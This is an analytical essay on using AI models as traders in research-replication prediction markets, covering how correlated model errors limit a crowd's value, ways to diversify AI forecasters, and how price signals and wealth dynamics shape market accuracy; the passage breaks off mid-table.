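AI systems can be good at choosing experiments without being especially good at forecasting their results. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts directed the same AI coder on a set of machine-learning problems. The best expert attempts took 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Opus 5.5 saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so it could recover quickly from a bad guess. A trader in a replication market has less opportunity to do this, because they get only one result per claim, often a year later.

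### How far parity with superforecasters carries over

On questions about world events, the best AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

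"Indistinguishable" here means that a test did not find a system significantly less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. Neither result proves a difference, but one is much more plausible for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old, since the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the newest models and the original superforecasters had no questions in common. The comparison therefore depends on adjusting each score for question difficulty, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time.

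Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives this problem more weight. The company provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment also objects that many of the questions can be settled from sports or climate databases, and that the systems may be copying the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. As of August 2026, Dominus (2026) found no entrant that reliably beat the market prices.

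The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no result had appeared by early December. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 contest still ranked above every individual bot.

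The case for near-parity no longer depends on the 2024 baseline, at least for short-term questions. It is much less certain that near-parity extends to research claims. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, and asks how quickly that success fades on other kinds of questions.

AI forecasters may do less well on replications than on world events. Today's polls, prices and news often settle much of a question about world events, but a forecaster of replications has to judge from a paper whether its result was partly luck. Superforecasters are also not the obvious benchmark for replications, since academics have done most of the trading in those markets. The last round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge was due to close on 1 June 2026, so the stronger models released in the autumn have not yet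 been tested on a new set of replications in it.

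## Whether AI traders make the same mistakes

A market relies on its traders' mistakes partly cancelling. How good a market of AI forecasters would be therefore depends on how accurate each one is and on how often they are wrong about the same claims in the same direction.

### What a correlated crowd is worth

Suppose N forecasters price the same set of claims. A forecaster's error on a claim is its probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Let each forecaster's errors have variance s² across claims, and let every pair of forecasters have the same error correlation, rho. The error of the average forecast is the average of the N errors. Its variance is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

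variance of the average = [N s² + N(N − 1) rho s²] / N² = s² [1 + (N − 1) rho] / N

The average of n independent forecasters would have a variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1) rho]

As the number of traders, N, grows, the equivalent number of independent traders, n, approaches 1/rho but never exceeds it. At rho = 0.70, ten traders are equivalent to 1.37 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to 1.43.

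| Error correlation | Three forecasters | Ten forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 0.40 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

The idea is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller group of independent ones, and derived upper bounds on the dependent group's value.

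The formula leaves out any error that is the same on every claim. Human traders overpriced the pooled replication findings by 14 percentage points on average. If every AI trader overpriced every claim by that amount, the correlation would not reflect it, because correlation measures only how errors vary around their mean. Averaging across traders would not remove the error either, so a low rho doesn't guarantee that a crowd's mistakes cancel.

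### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) built markets from copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a quiz designed around common misconceptions, and each had one true answer and one false one. Ten agents took turns trading under the LMSR, with b = 100 and three rounds per question. Each agent saw the current price, chose an answer, stated its confidence, and bet if that confidence was above the price.

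The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. At that level, if one copy gets a question wrong, another copy gets it wrong about 79% of the time, compared with 30% if their errors were independent.

The ten-agent market was 67.6% accurate, against 70.2% for one agent answering alone. The margins of error (5.2 and 1.7 points) overlap, so the market wasn't clearly worse than the single agent. But it was far below the accuracy of about 90% that a majority vote of ten agents with independent errors would reach if each were right 70% of the time. Adding agents didn't help, as accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% in markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents.

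The betting rule was a heuristic under which each agent staked a share of its money equal to the gap between its confidence and the price. This is not the stake that maximises expected profit under the LMSR. The agents also usually stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, regardless of how often they were right. A better rule might have produced better-calibrated prices, but it could not have supplied knowledge that none of the copies had.

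Begin and colleagues also measured correlation in four families of small models. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 between copies of the same model and averaged 0.40 between models from different families. At 0.40, ten traders are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, which is better than 1.4 but still low.

### Whether preference training is to blame

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the kinds of answers that raters preferred. They compared published versions of the Tulu 3 models from before and after this stage. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 among copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 among copies of the 70-billion-parameter model. The rise was larger in a third comparison, of models from Princeton, from 0.18 to 0.64. But the Princeton model was right only 54%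 of the time before preference training, and copies of a model that is mostly guessing will not agree much with each other.

These results are good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike, but much weaker evidence about whether it makes different companies' models more alike. The correlation between copies partly measures how consistently a model answers. A model that always gave the same answer would have a correlation of 1 with its copies even if it were an excellent forecaster. Losing the randomness in a model's answers may do a market little harm. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 68% to 78% during the same training stage, so an operator would probably still prefer the trained version.

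*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found no convergence in the errors of three different small open models trained with GRPO, a method that rewards better answers. The experiment ran each model with two prompts, and the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training lasted only 100 steps, so this doesn't rule out convergence in the much longer training that leading models receive.

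The choice of quiz also limits what the Tulu results can show. Models learn common misconceptions from largely the same text, so they may share more errors on TruthfulQA than they would on other questions. Begin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

### Why forecast errors always look correlated

Spiro measured how strongly the errors of three older commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were correlated on actual forecasting questions. On 568 resolved Metaculus questions, the pairwise correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably memorised left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78.

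Spiro estimates that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the formula gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2. At this correlation, 1.3 is the upper limit however many models are used.

However, 0.77 overstates how far the models share mistakes in judgment, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose that, without looking at any of the claims, one forecaster gives every claim a 0.6 chance of replicating and another gives every claim a 0.4 chance. Their errors are −0.4 and −0.6 when a claim replicates, and +0.6 and +0.4 when it fails, so the correlation between their errors is 1.

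Forecasters who do examine the claims can also have highly correlated errors, even when their mistakes in judgment are unrelated. Suppose every claim has a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters estimate it with independent mistakes that have a standard deviation of 0.15. The shared outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the forecaster's own mistakes contribute 0.0225. The error correlation is therefore 0.25/0.2725, or 0.92.

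Spiro cites a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, from earlier research on other questions. People who forecast the same 568 questions would be scored against the same outcomes, so their errors might also correlate strongly. A fair test would measure people and models the same way on the same questions.

The figures Spiro reports allow a rough correction. After removing the suspected leaks, the models' average Brier score was 0.234 and the human crowd's was 0.100. If the crowd's forecasts were the correct probabilities, chance in the outcomes would account for 0.100 of each model's squared error. That alone would produce a correlation of about 0.43 between the models' errors. For the correlation to reach 0.78, the models' departures from the crowd's forecasts would have to correlate at about 0.6. This is still a lot of shared error, but some of it is probably shared ignorance,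 since the models worked from a title and a background description while the crowd could follow the news.

All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. The correlation does not reflect this shared bias.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) provides evidence of shared error that doesn't rely on these correlations. Fifteen models without web search forecast 94 questions from the play-money exchange Manifold, all of which resolved after the models' training cutoffs. The simple average of their forecasts ranked the outcomes no better than chance, and its Brier score was 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time.

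An average that stayed near 50% would have scored about 0.25. To score 0.313, the models' average must typically have been about 25 percentage points away from the rate at which the questions resolved "yes". If the 15 models had made independent mistakes, these would mostly have cancelled out, leaving the average much closer to that rate. So the models must have leaned the same way, either on particular questions or across the whole set. Human traders did better on a larger, overlapping set of questions. Douven found that their prices from around the newest models' cutoff scored 0.132, half the models' 0.266.

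### Stronger models share more of their remaining errors

As models improve, they make fewer errors, but several studies find that the remaining errors are more likely to be shared across models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% among 349 models on another, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection.

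The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally tempting, which they rarely are, so human test-takers would probably exceed them too. The measure also has no direct equivalent for yes/no claims, because two forecasters who are both wrong have necessarily given the same answer. For those claims, it matters how often two forecasters are both wrong on the same claim.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether recent models from three companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) make the same mistakes. The models judged which of two responses to a prompt was better, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), so the three together were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. The errors of five small open models, which were right 66% of the time on average, correlated at 0.20.

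Wrong reference answers could explain some of this difference. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong and each judge independently makes a mistake 5% of the time. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would correlate at about 0.33. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong and the judges' true error rate were 3%, the correlation would be 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing reference answers made little difference to the correlation among weaker judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that wrong reference answers matter less. Unlucky replications would have the same effect in a research market. If a true finding misses the significance threshold by chance, every good forecaster appears to have made the same mistake.

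An answer key is less of a worry in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), which had models infer teammates' hidden characteristics from their behaviour in games and simulated tasks. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies of a model were wrong about the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. So when one copy was wrong, all three were wrong half the time for the weaker model and about 80% of the time for the stronger one. People showed a milder version of the same pattern.

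Misleading evidence can cause this kind of failure, since one ambiguous action by a teammate may fool every observer. A published paper can mislead traders in the same way. If a small study found an effect with p = 0.002 by chance, every trader who reads the paper sees the same impressive number.

There is less evidence on recent models as forecasters. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions and found that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more. In the best combination of five forecasts, either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro could be replaced with a loss of less than 0.1 points on a scale where 100 is perfect.

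Similar forecasts do not necessarily mean shared errors, because two excellent forecasters would also give similar probabilities. The experiment may also have made the models' forecasts more alike by collecting the research in advance and giving it to them in fixed prompts. Traders that did their own searches might differ more, unless they all found the same few pages.

Human tournaments offer only a loose comparison. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) analyzed 100 forecasters and found that they drew on very diverse information. It estimated how much their information overlapped but did not calculate error correlations like those reported for models.

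### What shared errors do to a price

Agreement among correlated traders can be mistaken for independent confirmation. Suppose three traders each give a claim a 70% chance of being true. If they started from even odds and each relied on separate evidence, the combined odds would be (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If they were copies of the same model that had read the same paper, the right price would still be 70%.

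If each copy of an AI forecaster treats the current price as independent evidence, the price can climb to 0.93. The first copy moves it to 0.70. The second combines that price with its own forecast of 0.70 and moves it to 0.84. The third moves it to 0.93, by which point the market has counted the same evidence three times. If such claims replicate 70% of the time, a price of 0.93 has an expected Brier score of 0.26, which is worse than the 0.21 for a price of 0.70 and the 0.25 for always forecasting 0.50.

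Shared overconfidence can have the same effect even if nobody looks at the price. Ten agents with $100 each, as in Begin and colleagues' markets, have more than enough money to move the price from 0.50 to 0.95, which costs about $230 when b = $100. If they all state a confidence of 0.95 but are right 70% of the time, nobody in the market will keep the price below 0.95.

Cautious models have the opposite problem. If they all start from the same base rate and adjust it only slightly, the prices bunch together, as they did in the Penn State markets, and a funder can't use them to choose between claims. The base rate may also be wrong for a new field. If that raises every price by 10 points, the ranking stays the same and the funder can still pick out the most doubtful claims. But an error that affects only some claims, such as too much trust in large surveys, changes the ranking.

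Traders in an ordinary market can profit by correcting a wrong price, but they won't try to if they all share the error. Suppose a claim has a 40% chance of replicating, every AI trader believes 70%, and the price is 0.70. With b = 100, a trader who knew the correct probability could expect to earn about 19 points by moving the price to 0.40, but the AI traders would leave it at 0.70 because it matches their belief.

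An outsider who corrected the price might not be able to keep it there. Moving it from 0.70 to 0.40 costs about 56 points, and the AI traders, whose estimates would still be near 0.70, would spend 69 points moving it back. An outsider with 300 points could afford five such corrections, while forty copies of the AI trader with 300 points each could reverse the price 173 times. The copies would lose money on average when the claim resolved, and the outsider would gain, but that might be a year later. Until then, anyone consulting the market would probably see a price close to 0.70.

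Markets also normally correct themselves by shifting money towards traders who have been right. Begin and colleagues built this in by letting agents keep their winnings from one question to the next. This correction works only if traders differ. When copies of the same agent make the same mistake with the same stakes, they all lose the same share of their money, so none gains influence relative to the others.

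### The missing measurement for research claims

None of these studies measured error correlation on research claims. They used quiz questions, world events, judgments of written responses and guesses about teammates, so an operator cannot simply put 0.70 or 0.77 into the formula to find out how many independent traders a replication market has.

AI traders' errors could well be highly correlated, because the traders would read the same paper, look up the same replication record and rely on many of the same cues, such as the p-value and the sample size. In Vivalt's study, GPT-6 Astra's repeated forecasts closely matched its first set, which is a strong hint that copies of one model would make similar mistakes. But that result concerns forecasts, not errors, and it doesn't show how similar two different models' errors would be.

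The second round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge produced data that could directly test whether AI forecasters make the same mistakes, since 15 teams forecast the same 130 claims. An analyst could calculate the correlation between each pair of teams' forecasts, separately for claims that replicated and claims that failed. All claims within a group have the same outcome, so differences in outcome could not explain correlations within it. Two good forecasters would still agree somewhat, because both would recognise obviously weak studies. The analyst would therefore need human forecasts of the same claims to judge whether the AI systems were unusually alike.

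Such a test would need far fewer new replications than a test of accuracy does. With 130 claims, an estimated correlation of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about ±0.13, or somewhat more within each group. That is precise enough to distinguish an error correlation of 0.2, at which ten traders are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, from a correlation of 0.7, at which they are equivalent to 1.4.

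## Making AI forecasters differ from one another

An operator who wants AI traders' mistakes to cancel can try to make the traders differ. How much this helps follows from an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 for groups of neural networks, and that Aitchison and colleagues apply to AI forecasters. Suppose N forecasters give a claim the probabilities p1 to pN, their average is m, and the outcome is y (1 or 0). Then

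(m − y)² = average of (pi − y)² − average of (pi − m)²

The group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts.

For example, suppose a claim is true and two forecasters give it 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The group's forecast is the average of the two, 0.7. Each member is 0.2 away from it, so the spread, measured as the average squared distance, is 0.04. The group's squared error is 0.13 − 0.04, or 0.09.

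A wider spread does not always make the group more accurate, because the members' errors can grow with it. If both forecasts had been 0.7, the spread would have been zero and the group's error would still have been 0.09. If the second forecast had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the spread would have quadrupled to 0.16, but the members' average error would have risen to 0.41 and the group's to 0.25. Douven warns that we cannot conclude from the identity that a more diverse crowd is more accurate, and cites forecasting data in which a wider spread went with larger errors.

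A forecaster is a useful addition to a group if it is wrong on different claims from the others and not much less accurate overall. Suppose an operator averages the forecasts of two forecasters, neither of which leans too high or too low overall, and the first has an average squared error of 0.20. If their errors correlate at 0.9, adding the second forecaster improves accuracy only if its average squared error is below about 0.22. At a correlation of 0.7, the limit rises to about 0.27.

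### Randomness and assigned roles

The easiest setting to change is temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks each word. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 for copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.85 to 0.54, and accuracy fell from 71.2% to 69.3%. At 1.5, the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy was down to 61.9%.

They also ran a market in which ten copies had different temperatures, from 0.2 to 1.8. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.45, and accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points, to 66.0%. The margins of error overlap, so the loss in accuracy could be due to chance. But there is good reason to expect a loss, because a higher temperature adds random mistakes without removing the shared ones.

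Suppose each of ten traders has an error variance of 0.20, of which 0.14 comes from mistakes they all share. The correlation between any two traders' errors is then 0.70, and the average forecast has an error variance of 0.14 + 0.06/10, or 0.146. If a higher temperature raises the random part of each trader's error variance from 0.06 to 0.14, the correlation drops to 0.50 and the effective number of forecasters rises from 1.4 to 1.8, but the average forecast gets slightly worse, with an error variance of 0.154. An operator who watched only the correlation would think that the market had improved.

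Begin and colleagues also gave ten copies different roles, such as skeptic, Bayesian and domain expert. This cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, which is not a clear gain because the margins of error were above five points. Roles are still worth trying because they add almost nothing to the cost.

Giving an agent a role, such as skeptic or enthusiast, helps only if it changes which claims the agent doubts. If a skeptic lowers every forecast by 0.10 and an enthusiast raises each one by 0.10, their average is the original forecast. A role also does not give an agent any knowledge that other copies of the same model lack.

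### Mixing models

Different models may have such knowledge. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 between small models from different families, the lowest for any of their remedies that kept accuracy up. But if an operator splits ten traders evenly between Llama and Qwen2.5, 20 of the 45 pairs still share a model. If those pairs correlate at about 0.60 and the rest at 0.40, the ten traders are equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters. If each trader came from a different family, they would be equivalent to about 2.2.

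Mixing may help less with commercial models on real forecasting questions. Spiro found much higher correlations between different companies' models there, although this was partly because the models were forecasting the same outcomes.

The choice of models matters as well as their number. Aitchison and colleagues tested combinations of five forecasts from a pool of five models, with at most three forecasts from any one model. They scored all 101 possible combinations on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used four of the models: two forecasts came from a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

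Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out the specially trained model lowered the score by about 0.6 points. Aitchison and colleagues say Grok 4 was valuable because its forecasts were less like the others'.

However, a gap of 1.7 points is small. Over 113 questions it adds up to about 190 points, which a team could gain by raising its forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 on nine questions that resolved "yes". Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which favours lucky teams, and they give no confidence intervals. They regard the ranking of the models as more reliable than the exact gaps. A new set of questions would be needed to test whether Grok 4 belongs in the team.

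Douven's results also favour unusual models, but call for similar caution. A learned formula for weighting 15 models gave more weight to those whose errors differed from the rest (a correlation of 0.48), and the weights were almost unrelated to each model's own accuracy (−0.08). The formula's Brier score was 0.241, far better than the simple average's but barely better than answering 50% every time, so most of the improvement could have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

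Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so the formula lowered its forecast when they raised theirs. A market has no direct equivalent. A trader that is reliably wrong loses its money, and its influence shrinks to zero unless another trader notices the pattern and bets the other way.

Mixing models may also make prices less stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that prices in asset markets with a mixture of language models can swing widely without any outside shock, and that profitable agents can add to the swings. The risk is smaller for a replication contract, because an experiment's result fixes the contract's final value, but prices could still swing while traders wait for that result.

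### Training a forecaster to differ

Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes training gpt-oss-120b by rewarding it for putting more probability on what happened. The model began well behind the leading models and ended marginally ahead of them, while its forecasts remained less correlated with theirs. Mantic, the company where Aitchison and colleagues work, co-wrote the post, which used questions from the same tournament as their study, so the two should count as roughly one finding.

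This kind of training needs good questions. *Curating the Future* generated questions from daily news and found that training on them directly made models worse. The questions became useful only after careful selection. Replication results are much scarcer than news, so discarding many of them could leave a developer with too few for training. If several developers train on the same public replication record, their models may also learn the same lessons and become more alike.

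*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) combines several kinds of signal to predict how training data will change an AI model's behaviour. One forecaster reads only a description of the case. Another also sees what happened to weaker models after the same training, and a third is an open model trained on past cases. A simple statistical model learns how to weight a set of such signals. A market for machine-learning claims could include similar traders, one of which would have results from weaker models that the others lack.

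### Different evidence for each agent

Copies of one model can make different forecasts if they read different things. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions, every two days for two weeks in September 2026. Once most of the outcomes were known, they had language models forecast from the stored results. The services had returned largely different pages, and switching the service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than switching the model did.

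Some of that difference may be because some services are worse for forecasting, and it doesn't show how strongly the errors were correlated. But if every trader in a market uses the same search service, they all miss the same pages, even if they run on different models.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, deliberately gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini partly different evidence. They collected up to 30 short documents for each of 375 questions from Polymarket. Every copy received the half that best matched the question's wording, plus a different third of the remaining documents. Each copy made a forecast and gave its reasons, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. A formula averaged the final forecasts, giving more weight to those further from 50%.

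| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided evidence, agents exchange forecasts and reasons | 0.178 |
| The same, but every agent reads everything | 0.193 |
| Divided evidence, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Divided evidence, agents exchange forecasts only | 0.211 |

The first two versions differ only in which evidence each forecaster reads, so the 0.015 gap between them is the fairest estimate of the effect of dividing the evidence. But when Li and colleagues ran the full version three times with the same model, it averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The 0.178 therefore looks like a good run, and much of the gap may be noise. The last row is discouraging for markets, where traders see each other's prices but not the reasons behind them.

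Leakage may have helped too. In Li and colleagues' main example, the question was whether buyers had committed over $1.8 billion to a cryptocurrency sale. One agent gave a probability of 0.86. Another cited a Polymarket page showing that the question had already resolved "no". After the agents exchanged reasons, the first lowered its forecast to 0.11. The agents also had a genuine figure of $1.39 billion, which might have been enough to settle the question. But if a test contains leaked answers, dividing the documents among agents can make a leak easier to notice, and discussion then spreads it.

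Li and colleagues calculate that dividing half of the evidence among three copies of a model would cut the correlation between their errors from 1 to 0.5. They derived this figure rather than measuring it, assuming that errors from separate documents are independent. The calculation also leaves out errors that come from the model itself, which all three copies would share whatever they read.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, compared the effects of mixing models and dividing information on 202 Metaculus questions. Each group had three members, either three copies of one model or one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured accuracy by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Among groups whose members all had the same information, the mixed groups were more accurate before discussion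 (0.501 against 0.525, where lower is better). Discussion then improved the mixed groups' log loss by about 4% but didn't help the copies.

Dividing the information did not clearly change the effect of discussion. But the background material that Schneider and Schramm supplied did not significantly improve the forecasts in the first place, so the members had little useful information to share. Their result gives some reason to doubt that dividing evidence helps, but it doesn't refute the idea.

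### Dividing up a research paper

For a research claim, one agent could study the statistics, another the data and code, and a third the earlier literature. All of them would need the claim, the criterion for success and the replication plan. Li and colleagues' scores were worse when agents shared only 30% of the documents, although the difference is small enough to be noise.

For the nap claim, the statistics agent starts from the 74% base rate for the claim's p-value. The literature agent might find two failed attempts to show a related effect and estimate 40%. The third agent reruns the original analysis and needs to know how much weight to give the result.

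In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, a language model reanalysed the data from 180 published studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of those it could analyse, but closely matched the original effect size in only 24%. Human reanalysts matched it in 28% of a smaller set. It is therefore normal for a reanalysis to find a somewhat different effect size, and this should hardly move the forecast. A different conclusion deserves more attention. Even a perfect match is only weak evidence that the finding will replicate, as SCORE's results showed.

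In machine learning, rerunning the code can come much closer to the replication itself. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an agent trained on tasks from 100 papers. Each task was to reproduce a figure without seeing the original, with limited time and computing power. A trader with such an agent could run a small version of the experiment before betting, though this would probably cost far more than reading the paper.

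Dividing the evidence also changes how an operator should combine the forecasts. Three forecasts of 0.70 from separate evidence justify a price of 0.93, as in the earlier example, but their average is still 0.70, so averaging them makes the price too cautious. It is just as easy to make the price overconfident, because the agents' evidence may overlap more than the operator realises. For instance, an unusually lucky original sample affects both the published statistics and any reanalysis of the same data.

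### How profits can undo the mix

If traders keep their winnings, each model's influence on the price changes every time a claim resolves. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses a market in which traders bet against each other and each maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting. The price is then the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their wealth. Each trader's wealth is multiplied by forecast/price if the claim turns out true, and by (1 − forecast)/(1 − price) if it turns out false.

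Traders that gave more probability to what happened gain money from the others. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, over any series of claims, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the money. This guarantee is strong, but it compares the market only with the best single trader. A good mix of traders can forecast better than any of its members, and nothing in the way money moves between traders preserves that mix.

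Suppose two types of model start with equal money, and every claim has a 60% chance of replicating. On each claim, a coin toss decides which type forecasts 0.7 and which forecasts 0.5. The types are equally good, and while they have equal money the price is 0.6, which is exactly right. But money moves between them by luck. After 100 resolved claims, there is an even chance that one type holds more than 94% of the money, and the price will then be close to 0.69 or 0.51.

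Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, observed this kind of concentration among copies of Claude Opus 4.8 that bet in a shared pool for 40 rounds. Three agents saw the same signal with different amounts of noise, and the one with the clean signal ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. That did no harm, since the others had only noisier versions of its signal. But in a second market, two agents with identical information ended with unequal wealth in two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents tended to bet everything, so one stray bet could ruin an agent permanently.

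Smaller stakes slow this down. If the two types in the example bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, the luckier one would typically hold about 63% of the money after 100 claims. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' simulations, bets of that size also kept wealth more evenly spread, but made the price react more to recent results. An operator could instead give every trader fresh points each round, as SCORE did, or cap the share of money any one model family controls.

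All of these limits leave more money with bad forecasters, so the market is slower to give reliable traders more weight. The limits are probably still worthwhile for research claims, because so few claims resolve each year that early profits mostly reflect luck.

### What an operator could monitor

Begin and colleagues recommend that trading platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider making traders disclose which models they use. Monitoring is slow in a replication market because platforms can calculate the necessary error correlations only after claims resolve.

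In the meantime, an operator could collect sealed forecasts before trading opens and compare them across models, since forecasts may converge once the traders see a price. Near-identical forecasts would be suspicious on claims with mixed evidence, though not on obviously weak studies. The operator could also publish each model family's share of the money next to the price. A funder might reasonably put less trust in a price of 0.80 if a single family supplied 90% of the money behind it.

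Disclosure is hard to enforce because a trader can lie about its model or may not know which one a service is running. Models with different brand names can also behave alike, like the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues found almost always made the same mistakes. An operator could check for this by giving every trader the same few hundred trial questions and looking for near-identical wrong answers.

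Full public disclosure would also help market manipulators. If they knew that most traders ran on one model, they could search for claims which that model forecasts poorly. Traders could instead report their models privately to the operator, which would publish only the totals. They should also report their search services and main sources, since traders on different models may all be reading the same few pages.

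## Whether AI traders learn from each other's trades

Traders in a market see the price move before they trade, so they can infer something about what the others know and revise their own forecasts. Averaging forecasts doesn't change the individual forecasts. These revisions can make the price far more accurate than the average of the traders' first guesses, but a trader can also copy the price without adding any information.

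### Three findings and one price

Suppose the nap claim will replicate if and only if three conditions hold: the original data are sound, the original analysis has no coding error, and the replication's memory test is sensitive enough. Each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding, so the claim starts with a 12.5% chance of replicating. Three agents each check a different condition and find that it holds. Each agent then forecasts a 25% chance, because it has no information about the other two conditions. Their average forecast is also 25%, although their findings together show that the claim is certain to replicate.

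In a market, the agent that checked the data trades first and moves the price to 0.25. The agent that checked the code can infer that the data are sound, because a problem with the data would have sent the price to 0. Its own check also found no problem, so it raises the price to 0.50. The agent that checked the memory test can then infer that both other conditions hold, and it moves the price to 1. If the last two agents had ignored what the price implied, each would have found it equal to its own forecast of 0.25 and would not have traded.

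Some evidence cannot reach the price through trading, however well the traders reason. Suppose a replication will succeed only if it uses the same version of a questionnaire as the original study. One agent knows which version the original researchers used, and another knows which one the replicators will use. Neither fact alone changes the chance of a match, so both agents keep their forecasts at 0.50 and never trade, though one message between them would settle the claim. Economists call a contract "separable" if traders cannot get stuck like this. In theory, rational traders will always bring the price of a separable contract to the truth.

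### What AI agents inferred from prices

Galanis tested that prediction with language models. Three agents took turns trading under an LMSR with b = 100, for three, six or nine rounds. They received yes/no signals about a company's sales, and a known rule linked the signals to the contract's payout. The prompt showed how far trades of various sizes would move the price, so bad arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 576 more in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

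All the contracts were separable, but some required much more reasoning than others. The table's last two columns show how often the closing price came within 0.1 of the truth for the four most capable January teams and for the April models.

| Difficulty | Contract pays if | Prices rational agents would set in turn | Median probability on the correct answer, January | Near the truth, best January teams | Near the truth, April |
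|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are "yes" (all three are) | 0.75, 1, 1 | almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
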